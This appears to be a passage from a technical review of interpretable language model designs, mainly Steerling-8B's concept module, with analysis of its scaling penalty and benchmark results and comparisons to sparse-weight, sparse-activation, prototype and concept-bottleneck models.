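*Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026), an engineer's account of running the February 2026 model at home, gives the only available figure for the known concepts alone. For the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", known concepts made up 7% to 18% of the total at each token and about 10% overall, and unknown concepts made up most of the rest. This is weak evidence because it covers one sentence and Morishige doesn't explain how the shares were calculated. They may describe the size of the parts of the hidden state rather than their effect on the logits.

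The same test shows that concepts vary in how well they fit the word. At "popular", the most active concept favoured "popular" and "famous" and had an activation of 0.98. At "Python", the most active concept favoured programming terms such as "TypeString", which are related to Python but barely describe it.

Guide Labs has published a notebook that splits each token's logit into known, unknown and residual parts, so it should be easy to get a better estimate by averaging the known part over a large body of text.

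A small share for the known concepts would matter less if people could understand the unknown ones. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs tries to name the unknown concepts after training, based on the tokens each one favours. Examples include British spelling, "you" in six languages and numbers written as words. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's internal values, the unknown concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and the known ones between 0.35 and 0.45, but a judge model rated the two groups about equally crisp.

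Many unknown concepts may therefore be readable, and the share of the output that a person could follow may be well above 10%. But names assigned this way are post-hoc explanations of units inside an intrinsically interpretable model. The names describe which words a unit makes more likely, but may not describe what activates it. For example, a unit that favours British spellings might be activated by the topic of cricket.

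### Whether the concepts cause the output

Sceptics object that training concepts to activate on the right text may not make them causes of the output. The concept loss rewards a "contract law" unit for activating on legal text, but a model could satisfy that loss and still choose its words mainly with the unknown concepts, much as a classifier can display "black wings" without using it to identify the bird. Training a model to show a sign of interpretability can also make that sign less trustworthy, because the model may learn to show it without being interpretable.

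Guide Labs' answer starts from the fact that each logit is an exact sum of terms, including terms for known concepts. If a user deletes a concept's term and holds everything else fixed, the logit changes by exactly the predicted amount. An active concept therefore has some effect on the logits. This doesn't show that the effect is large or that the concept's name describes it, since the arithmetic would be just as exact with random embeddings.

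Madsen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call an attribution causally faithful if it correctly predicts the effect of changing a unit, and semantically faithful if the unit's name is accurate and the named units account for enough of the prediction. An attribution to a "sports" unit that also encodes gender would be causally faithful but not semantically faithful. They also warn that a dominant residual would make the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". A dominant unknown part would raise the same problem for anyone using the names to interpret a prediction.

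The company's other evidence comes from steering, which changes a concept's strength to influence what the model writes. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average score for concept presence from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the score for writing quality from 1.633 to 1.371. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that similar edits reduced harmful answers from 80% to 29% on a set of risky prompts.

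These results show that the concept embeddings are useful controls, but they are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on the named concepts. To promote a concept, the system adds its embedding to the hidden state at every layer from a chosen point onward. The added signal affects the later layers, the unknown concepts and the residual as well as the named unit. Researchers can steer ordinary black-box models in the same way, by adding directions to their hidden states.

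Madsen and colleagues' method for suppressing a concept is even less informative on this point. Besides pushing the hidden state away from the concept, it lowers the logits of the words the concept's embedding favours. That penalty doesn't depend on how active the concept was, so it would remove words about landlords even if the landlord concept had played no part in choosing them.

Their early tests also show that a high concept contribution doesn't guarantee control. After pretraining, when the score was already 0.851, steering worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The module uses one set of weights to detect a concept and another to write it into the output, so adding the output embedding doesn't necessarily trigger the detector. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the absence of such additions during training.

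They fixed much of this by training the model to respond. In four short phases of mid-training, they added concept embeddings at words that expressed those concepts. One extra loss trained the detector to activate, and another trained the model to predict words typical of the concept. The table shows the effect on 72 random concepts, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 2. "Prompting" means describing the concept in the prompt. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

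| Model and method | Concept present | Writing quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering improved after mid-training but only matched what prompting had achieved on the pretrained model. Some of the improvement came from researchers directly training the model to respond to steering. A concept can therefore steer the model well while contributing very little to its ordinary predictions.

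### How to measure the named share

The most direct measurement would give the final layer different parts of the hidden state (known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual) and record the cross-entropy loss on held-out text. Replacing each missing part with its average value would avoid giving the layer an unusual input. As an invented example, suppose the loss is 7.0 nats when all three parts are averages, 5.8 with the true known part, 3.0 when the true unknown part is added, and 2.8 with the complete hidden state. The known concepts would then account for 1.2 of the 4.2 nats of improvement, or 29%, and the residual for only 0.2 nats.

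The order in which the parts are added matters if they overlap. Adding the unknown concepts first might reduce the loss to 3.2 nats. The known concepts would then reduce it by only another 0.2, and the residual would make up the remaining difference. Reporting both orders would give a range for the named share, and a wide range would show that the unknown concepts duplicate much of the information in the known ones. Retraining the final layer on the known concepts alone would also be useful, because the existing layer was trained with all the parts present.

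None of this would show whether the names are accurate, so the measurement needs a control with meaningless names. Researchers could train a second small model on the same text after moving each chunk's labels to a random other chunk, so that the labels are as common as before but no longer describe the text. If the known part of that model reduced the loss by just as much, the benefit would come from the extra units rather than the labels' meaning.

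To test an individual concept such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations", researchers could find passages where it is active without steering, delete its term while holding the other parts fixed, and see which predictions get worse. If these are mostly predictions of words such as "lease" and "eviction", the model was using the concept as its name implies. If the predictions barely change, the model was making little use of the concept. If predictions of unrelated words also get worse, the concept was encoding something its name doesn't describe.

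## Whether the cost grows as language models get larger

Steerling-8B comes in only one size, so it can't show how the penalty from a concept module changes with scale, and the most capable language models are much larger. A module that raised the loss by 1% at every size would be easy to accept, but a penalty that doubled with each tenfold increase in compute would soon be too large to accept. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the module and compared how quickly each kind improved.

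### How an IsoFLOP test works

Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, the number of additions and multiplications a training run performs. A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot, and both extremes give poor results. An IsoFLOP test looks for the best compromise at each budget:

1. Choose a budget C, such as 10²⁰ FLOPs.
2. Train models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows.
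3. Plot the final loss against the logarithm of model size and fit a parabola. Its lowest point estimates the best loss, L\*(C), and the best size.
4. Repeat at other budgets and fit the power law L\*(C) = k·C^α.

Training on one token takes roughly 6P + 12LdN FLOPs, where P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, d the length of the hidden state and N the length of the text, here 4,096 tokens. With 10²⁰ FLOPs, a model with 400 million parameters can train on about 29 billion tokens, and one with 1.5 billion parameters on about 9 billion.

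The exponent α is negative because loss falls as compute rises. With an α of −0.060, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.060, or 0.87. The percentage gap in loss between two kinds of model stays constant as compute rises if they have the same α, and grows or shrinks if they don't.

Removing even a small difference in loss can take much more compute. At a scaling exponent α of −0.060, making up for a 1% higher loss takes 18% more compute, and a 5% higher loss takes 2.3 times as much.

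### The fitted slopes

For each of the four families in the table, Madsen and colleagues used four budgets and trained four to six model sizes per budget.

| Family | Exponent α | 90% interval | Fall in loss with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.062 to −0.058 | 13% |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | −0.072 to −0.067 | 15% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.057 to −0.049 | 11% |
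| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | −0.075 to −0.069 | 15% |

The concept models appear to improve faster than the plain ones as size increases, but Madsen and colleagues don't conclude that the concept models would eventually overtake the plain ones, because every concept model has the same library of known concepts, however small the model is. The library takes up most of the smallest models, which raises their loss and makes the later improvement look steeper than it would be at larger scale.

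The next table shows how quickly this burden shrinks. The last column applies their formula for the module's computation to the sizes they list.

| Size without the module | Module's share of all parameters | Extra computation per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 191% |
| 200 million | 38% | 31% |
| 800 million | 18% | 14% |
| 8 billion (Steerling-8B) | 4% | 3% |

With a fixed amount of compute, extra computation per token means fewer training tokens. If that computation were wasted, it would raise an autoregressive model's loss by about 1.6% at 200 million parameters and 0.8% at 800 million. The best model size grows three- or fourfold with each tenfold increase in compute, so this effect would narrow the gap by roughly 0.8 percentage points per tenfold increase. The fitted exponents imply that the gap actually narrows by about 2.3 points for autoregressive models and 4.3 for diffusion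 models. Wasted computation explains perhaps a third of the narrowing for autoregressive models and less for diffusion models. The smallest models may also make poor use of the module's many parameters, as Madsen and colleagues suggest, or learn less about language because they must also satisfy the concept losses.

They expect the module to take up less than 1% of a frontier-scale model. This estimate depends on the library staying the same size, but they also hope to expand it to millions of concepts. With the present design, a million known concepts would add about 8 billion parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, doubling its size.

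### Whether the offset is small and fixed

The technical report states that the module shifts the scaling exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset", while the project page by Madsen and colleagues describes "the same slope and a small constant gap" in loss. These claims differ because a fixed shift in the exponent makes the loss gap change as compute increases. The fits also don't support equal slopes, since the intervals for the models with and without concepts don't overlap in either pair.

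The published numbers show the gap narrowing by something like 0.07 nats per tenfold increase in compute for autoregressive models and 0.15 for diffusion models, but its size is unclear. The report gives the exponents but not the constants k or the best loss at each budget, so the gap can't be calculated from its tables. One of the four power laws can be recovered, because extending the one for diffusion models with concepts to Steerling-8B's compute gives 2.25 nats, which implies a loss of about 3.6 nats at 10²⁰ FLOPs. There is no equivalent figure for plain diffusion models.

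The evidence also covers a shorter range than the "three orders of magnitude" in the report's abstract. The plain models had budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the concept models from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰. The highest budget is about 50 times the lowest, which is less than two orders of magnitude. The two ranges overlap only between 10¹⁹ and roughly 10²⁰, so the largest concept models have no plain counterparts. Madsen and colleagues gave the concept models higher budgets because the module is larger than the rest of the network at the smallest sizes, which made the estimates there unreliable.

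The unequal budgets probably didn't cause the steeper slopes. Loss curves tend to flatten as they approach the minimum loss set by the unpredictability of language, so fitting the concept models at higher budgets should have made their slopes shallower. The fitting method is a more general concern. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes systematic errors in IsoFLOP parabola fits that can arise when the loss curve is lopsided or the tested sizes aren't centred on the best one. Some of these errors change as compute increases, and the reported intervals would not account for them because they come from resampling the scatter around each parabola.

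For diffusion models, the slope also depends on how researchers measure the loss. Madsen and colleagues scored the same plain diffusion models in four ways and got exponents from −0.071 to −0.039. That spread is larger than the difference the concept module makes. Much of it comes from how many tokens are hidden. The exponent was −0.120 with 10% of the text hidden and −0.013 with 90% hidden, because extra training hardly helps a model guess words from almost no context. The models with and without concepts were scored the same way, so the comparison within each pair is fair, but a different scoring method might give a different gap.

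An earlier test also gives some support for a small penalty. In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues compared three sizes of each kind of model and described "a modest constant penalty" in loss at equal compute. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same with and without the module. This is surprising because their post describes the stricter design without a residual, and removing the residual later clearly reduced quality in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The benchmark average could have hidden a similar drop, since small models barely beat guessing on several of the tests.

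Neither test found a penalty that grows with scale. This is useful evidence against a rapidly growing penalty in small models with an unnamed channel, but the shared compute budgets span only a tenfold range, which is a weak basis for predictions about models trained with thousands of times as much compute.

### Predicting the 8-billion-parameter model

Madsen and colleagues also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. A straight power law would eventually predict a loss of zero, so they fitted a formula with a floor:

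L(P, D) = L∞ + A/P^a + B/D^b,

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The formula predicted 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The straight power law did much worse, with its prediction of 2.25.

An error of 0.11 nats is good for a prediction at about 250 times the largest compute budget used for the small models. But Steerling-8B did worse than predicted, and at the fitted slope of −0.072, making up the difference would take about 1.8 times as much compute, or more if the curve flattens. Steerling-8B's mix of training text and masking schedule also differed from those of the small models, so the concepts may have had nothing to do with the error.

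The prediction shows that developers can roughly forecast how a concept model will perform. Measuring how much the concepts worsen performance also requires a prediction for a plain diffusion model of the same size, and the fits aren't precise enough for that. The estimated floor for plain diffusion models is 2.66 nats, which is above the 2.61 predicted for Steerling-8B. Taken literally, this means that an 8-billion-parameter concept model should beat a plain one with unlimited parameters and data. The 90% interval for the floor is 1.95 to 2.84 nats for plain models and 0.14 to 2.47 for concept models, so these estimates are too uncertain to show which kind of model is better in the long run.

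### Whether larger models bypass their concepts

Ismail and colleagues note that a larger network could keep its loss low by relying less on its concepts, so a constant loss gap might hide a decline in interpretability. In the later test, all four interpretability measures improved with compute, in both autoregressive and diffusion models. Concept detection and the separation of known from unknown concepts improved mainly with model size, while the match between a concept's name and the words it makes more likely improved mainly with the amount of training text.

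Fits based on compute alone predicted a concept contribution of 0.915 and an alignment score of 3.87 for Steerling-8B. After mid-training, the model scored slightly lower on both, at 0.876 and 3.77. Its overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55. That was better than the 2.16 predicted by one formula but worse than the 0.62 predicted by another, which treats parameters and tokens separately. The rising concept contribution suggests that larger models don't rely more on the residual, but the measure pools known and unknown concepts, so larger models could still be relying less on known concepts and more on unknown ones.

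### Steerling-8B against other open models

The published evidence at 8 billion parameters consists of benchmark scores. Madsen and colleagues compare the base model, before instruction training, with six open models on seven tests. These cover common sense (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA), school science (ARC-Challenge), academic knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (GSM8K and MATH). The last column of the table below leaves out the two mathematics tests.

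| Model | Training compute | Average of seven | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Steerling-8B's average score is about 11% below the mean of the other six models. Its average is higher than those of Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of the math test, GSM8K, where it scored 44.4, Llama 2 scored 13.1 and DeepSeek scored 17.4. On the other five tests, it has the lowest average of all seven models.

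The researchers took the other scores from earlier reports instead of rerunning the tests, so differences in how the questions were asked could affect the comparison. For example, OLMo 2's score of 79.8 on ARC-Challenge is more than 26 points above any other model's, which suggests a different test format. The compute figures are also approximate. Guide Labs originally said stronger models used 2 to 10 times as much compute as Steerling-8B, and the later report raises the upper figure to 16 times.

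The comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025, but the report came out in June 2026. It leaves out OLMo 3, a 2025 successor to OLMo 2, even though Steerling-8B's instruction training used data from that project. Open models of this size have generally improved since the comparison models came out, so an up-to-date comparison would probably show a larger gap.

After instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on six tests, compared with a mean of 45.4 for five other models. It still beat Llama 2 (27.9) but now trailed DeepSeek (37.4) as well as the other three, which averaged between 51.7 and 55.4. These averages include two harder tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so they aren't comparable with the base models' averages.

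### What else could explain the gap

The model's training data probably explains its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek in mathematics, and may explain part of its deficit against newer models. Only slightly more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were mathematics or code, and the pretrained model scored 14.0 on GSM8K. Mid-training added much more of both, and the score rose to 44.4. In a separate trial, just 10 billion tokens of a mathematics-heavy mixture had nearly the same effect.

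The masking schedule also hurt the model. It raised the average share of hidden tokens from 20% to 80% during pretraining. MMLU scores peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to heavy masking leaving the model too little context to learn from. They tested this with two further runs of 10 billion tokens each. The MMLU score rose from 29.8 to 41.6 with a uniform spread of masking rates and fell to 28.0 with heavy masking. Mid-training used the uniform spread and raised the score to 46.4, but we can't tell how good the model would have been if it had been trained that way throughout pretraining.

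The diffusion objective may be a larger handicap than either. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) finds that masked diffusion models need 14 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models and got a factor of 17.8 using the usual estimate of a diffusion model's loss, which assumes the model fills in tokens in random order. When they calculated the exact loss for the order the model actually uses, the factor fell to 12.8. Generating text in blocks of 32 tokens lowered it to 9.6, and smaller blocks lowered it further.

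These factors apply at 10²⁰ FLOPs. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs and blocks of 64 tokens, and Wang and colleagues didn't test its design. If a factor of 10 to 18 still held at its scale, an autoregressive model could reach the same loss with about 4 to 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That difference would be far larger than the 3% of extra computation that the concept module adds.

Benchmark scores don't follow loss so closely, however. LLaDA is also a masked diffusion model, yet it slightly outscored Llama 3, which used about eight times as much compute. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) compared models with 1.7 billion parameters. A different type of diffusion model had a worse loss on ordinary text than the autoregressive and masked diffusion models, but beat both on GSM8K after fine-tuning.

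LLaDA is the most useful of the six for judging the concept module because it has the same objective as Steerling-8B, is about the same size, and had only about twice the compute. Steerling-8B matched it on HellaSwag and did better on PIQA and ARC-Challenge, but was 11 points behind on WinoGrande, 20 on MMLU, 26 on GSM8K and 23 on MATH. A module that made every prediction a little worse would probably have lowered the scores on all of these tests, so the uneven results suggest that the gaps come from data and masking. This evidence is weak because the concepts could also make some kinds of knowledge harder to learn than others.

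Steerling-8B may have fallen further behind after instruction training because that training was light. It consisted only of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with a recipe adapted from LLaDA's. Steerling-8B's average score on MMLU, GSM8K and MATH rose by 1.8 points over the base model's, and LLaDA's rose by 1.0, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek gained 15 points or more. Since LLaDA doesn't use concepts and also gained little, the wider gap isn't good evidence that concepts interfere with instruction training.

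### The missing control

Madsen and colleagues report no comparison between Steerling-8B and the same diffusion model trained without concepts. In their closest test at this size, they repeated a short mid-training run with and without the steering exercises, and benchmark scores changed little. Both versions had the concept module, so the test shows whether teaching the model to respond to steering lowers its scores, but not whether the concepts do.

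A full control would be expensive but feasible, since pretraining Steerling-8B took 320 A100 processors about 21 days, or 161,000 processor-hours. There appears to be no published test of a concept-based language model at frontier scale, with or without a control, so claims about that scale are extrapolations.

A smaller experiment could show whether the penalty grows. Researchers could train one plain model and one concept model at each of three compute budgets, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs, using the existing fits to choose model sizes. The six runs would take about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs in total, less than a third of what Steerling-8B used. Each pair would share data and a masking schedule, but the plain model would get slightly more text to equalise the compute. If the penalty started at 1% and doubled at each step, it would reach 4% at the largest budget. That should be easy to distinguish from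 a constant 1% penalty, provided that researchers repeated a few runs at the smallest budget to measure how much the loss varies by chance.

Adding a concept model without a residual at each budget would raise the total to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOPs. These models matter because we could learn little about how much quality is lost by relying on concepts from a constant penalty in models with the residual. If the penalty stayed constant with the residual but grew without it, larger models would depend increasingly on information outside the concepts.

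## What other interpretable language models give up

Steerling-8B has readable parts, and its developers named many of them before training, so its results can't show whether the names or the structure itself lowers quality. Some other language models have readable parts without preassigned names. Their designers limit how units connect, limit how many can be active, or build each prediction from patterns in the training text. If these models also lose quality, names can't be the whole cause.

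### Keeping most weights at zero

In an ordinary language model, each unit connects to thousands of others, so it is hard to trace how the model arrived at a prediction. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed almost all of these connections. They trained models on Python code, using an architecture much like GPT-2's. After each training update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept usually fell during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

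Nobody specifies what the units in these models should mean. To measure how readable the models are, the OpenAI team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections between them) that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other unit frozen at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss on Python code.

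The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron is active at an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

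Sparsity makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss. One reason is that a wider model has more positions for each nonzero weight, and the choice of position carries information, about 4.7 bits per nonzero weight when one weight in ten is nonzero and 11.4 bits when one in 1,000 is. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

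### Why sparse weights are so expensive

The comparison of circuits uses models with equal loss, so it does not show the extra compute that sparsity requires. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar capability. The slope that Madsen and colleagues measured for plain autoregressive models implies that 100 times as much compute lowers the loss by 24%, and 1,000 times as much by 34%. That slope comes from larger models of general text, so it is only a rough guide here. Still, the penalty for sparsity is far larger than the small, fixed offset that Madsen and colleagues report for a concept module.

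Hardware accounts for part of the difference. Graphics processors multiply dense blocks of numbers much faster than scattered numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. The OpenAI team found that skipping the zeros saves time only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero. Training has a further problem because it needs a dense calculation to determine whether a weight that is now zero should replace one in use.

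The team expects better software to narrow the gap but not close it, and thinks these models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. The team also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes both the size limit and the extra compute as unsolved problems.

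### Whether the small circuits describe the model

A small circuit is a good explanation only if the full model works the same way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third.

The search also found circuits for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". It would not have learned this pattern from any story, yet a circuit of about 30 units did the task with more than 95% accuracy. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" took only about 10 units, so the real task was easier. Still, the search can evidently assemble a working circuit from parts that the full model uses for other purposes.

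In another task, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. The prompts used to search for circuits always paired people of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by identifying the first person's sex or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same sex, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must have used the first method. Many of the circuits got almost all of these prompts wrong.

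Drori blames the search procedure, not sparse training. The replication also set the excluded units to zero, while the OpenAI team held them at their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. With averages, though, even the "he" or "she" task took about 100 units. The 16-fold advantage therefore needs retesting with a search that checks whether the full model works the same way as the circuit.

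Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights instead of circuits in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They remove one weight, record which predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing when the weight matters. The weight passes if the rule reliably predicts its effects on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass |
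|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 0.4% |

Because the two story models share an architecture, the difference in their interpretability shows that sparse training helps. But even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description. Weights with larger effects were more likely to have one, and roughly a quarter of those in the sparse models did. So far, the extra compute has produced models that people can only partly interpret.

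Starting from a finished model may avoid the need for sparse pretraining. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense weight matrix W with a product AB, where A and B consist mostly of zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit with few connections. Replacing a single matrix this way preserved the model's predictions as well as older replacement methods did, with less than 1% of the training data those methods used. The researchers tested single replacements in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, where they also had to retrain the nonzero values. It is not yet known whether errors would accumulate if every matrix were replaced in a much larger model.

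### Limiting the active neurons

A less compute-intensive approach keeps the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applies this to a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 feed-forward neurons, and only the eight with the highest values stay active at each token.

The readability score measures how well a language model can pick out new passages that activate a neuron, using a description it wrote from the passages that activate that neuron most. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, so the improvement comes mainly from sparsity, not width.

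To match the dense model's loss, the sparse one needed eight times as many feed-forward neurons. That amounts to about 21 million feed-forward weights instead of 2.6 million. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different settings and fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015,

where M is the number of feed-forward neurons per layer divided by the length of the hidden state, and K is the number of active neurons. According to this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same.

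The paper suggests that highly sparse models may not need to sacrifice performance, because other kinds of large model already use very wide layers without a matching rise in computation. Its own design saves less computation than this comparison suggests, because it has to calculate all 8,192 values to find the eight largest. Up to 23% of the neurons in the widest layers also stopped activating. The formula describes one tiny model on very simple text, and nobody has shown that it holds for larger models.

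### Building predictions from prototypes

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, describe PRISM, a design developed partly at Guide Labs. It changes only the end of the network. PRISM has a bank of learned vectors called prototypes, each of which training pulls towards hidden states that occur in real text. At each token, the model works as follows:

1. It measures the similarity between the hidden state z and every prototype, using the cosine of the angle between them.
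2. It keeps the k most similar prototypes and ignores any with negative similarity.
3. It adds up those prototypes in proportion to their similarities aᵢ and calls the rest of the hidden state the residual, r.
4. The final layer W turns both parts into token scores: Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢWpᵢ.

A person can look up which training passages are closest to a prototype and which words it makes more likely. For example, one prototype is active after phrases such as "cultivates in each student a sense of" and makes "purpose" and "belonging" more likely. The model learns its prototypes without labels, and another language model names them afterwards.

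As in Steerling-8B, the parts add up to the original hidden state, so the final layer loses no information. PRISM can still predict less well than an ordinary model because its extra training objectives change the hidden states. Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with GPT-style models that used the same backbone and 10 billion training tokens. In the table, the added loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities, and the last column gives the change in average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

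| Training text and model size | Perplexity, GPT | Perplexity, PRISM | Added loss (nats) | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 0.094 | −1.32 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 0.126 | −1.32 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 0.127 | −2.13 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 0.046 | +0.06 |
| Nemotron-CC, 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 0.144 | −2.35 |

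The benchmark differences look minor, but making up the loss in perplexity can take much more training data. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 40 to 50 billion tokens to reach the perplexity that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. On FineWeb-Edu, the largest PRISM model needed fewer than 20 billion.

These results don't show a clear trend with scale. The gap on FineWeb-Edu seems to shrink at 1.6 billion parameters, but that run had twice as many prototypes as the smaller runs and kept 32 active instead of 256. The gap on the other dataset is the largest in the table.

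In smaller experiments on children's stories, removing the objectives that tie prototypes to real text lowered the loss only from 1.251 to 1.244 nats, but made the prototypes much harder to understand. Without these objectives, the prototype that contributed most in a sentence about a birthday cake favoured "tiger" and "gorilla". With them, the top prototype favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". This fits the Rashomon argument, since two models with nearly equal loss differed greatly in readability, and the added objectives led training to the more readable one. Both models had prototypes, so the difference between them doesn't include the full increase in loss relative to an ordinary GPT.

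The residual remains important. In the standard story model, which uses 16 active prototypes, removing the residual raised the loss by 0.636 nats, which cuts the geometric mean of the true token's probability almost in half. Removing the prototypes instead raised the loss by about 8 nats, so the model relies on them much more than on the residual. With 64 active prototypes, removing the residual added only 0.196 nats, but a person would then have four times as many prototypes to read for each word.

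### Generating text beside named concepts

In the designs above, components get names only after training, if at all. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) instead add named concepts to a pretrained language model in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. Their text generator, CB-LLM, has a layer with named concept units and an unnamed channel, and both contribute to the score of each possible next token. To keep the channel from duplicating the named concepts, they train it adversarially against a model that detects those concepts in the channel's output.

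The paper reports that its generator performs as well as standard black-box models, and it describes a chatbot with the same design that detects toxic requests and lets a user control its replies. This is useful for controlling a few properties of the text. It is weak evidence about how much quality a model loses when concepts must explain every word, because the unnamed channel can supply grammar, facts and anything else the concepts leave out. The model also learned most of its language skills before the constraint was added. The protein models and Steerling-8B trained with concepts from the beginning, which is a harder test.

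### Word senses, codes and aligned weights

The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues covers three other designs, all of which originated before 2025. Backpack language models, from 2023, give every word in the vocabulary several fixed "sense vectors" for its different meanings. To predict the next word, the model computes

Σ αᵢ(x) vᵢ,

where vᵢ is a sense vector of a word in the text and αᵢ(x) is a weight that depends on the whole text x. The weights can't be negative. A user who edits one sense of "bank" therefore changes its contribution wherever that sense is used. However, the sum doesn't explain why the model gave one sense more weight than another.

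Codebook features, from 2024, replace a hidden state with a combination of a few vectors from a list the model learns without labels. Many of these vectors have a recognisable meaning. This constraint is stricter than PRISM's because it discards the part of the hidden state that the vectors don't capture, whereas PRISM adds that part back. According to the survey, the experiments used fairly small models and few tasks, so the effect at larger scales is unknown.

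B-cos networks, first developed for images in 2022, change the basic calculation inside the network. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, which gives a result proportional to the cosine of the angle between them. With weights w scaled to length 1, a B-cos unit outputs

‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|^B × sign(cos(x, w)).

In a B-cos network, the exponent B sets how strongly a unit's response depends on the alignment between its input and its weights. With B at 1, the unit is an ordinary linear unit. With B at 2, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces half the response of a linear unit, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. This pushes the weights to align with the inputs that matter, so a person can more reliably see how much each input word contributed. In 2025, researchers applied the idea to language models by converting and fine-tuning pretrained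 ones. These models explain a prediction through its input words but don't provide concepts to edit.

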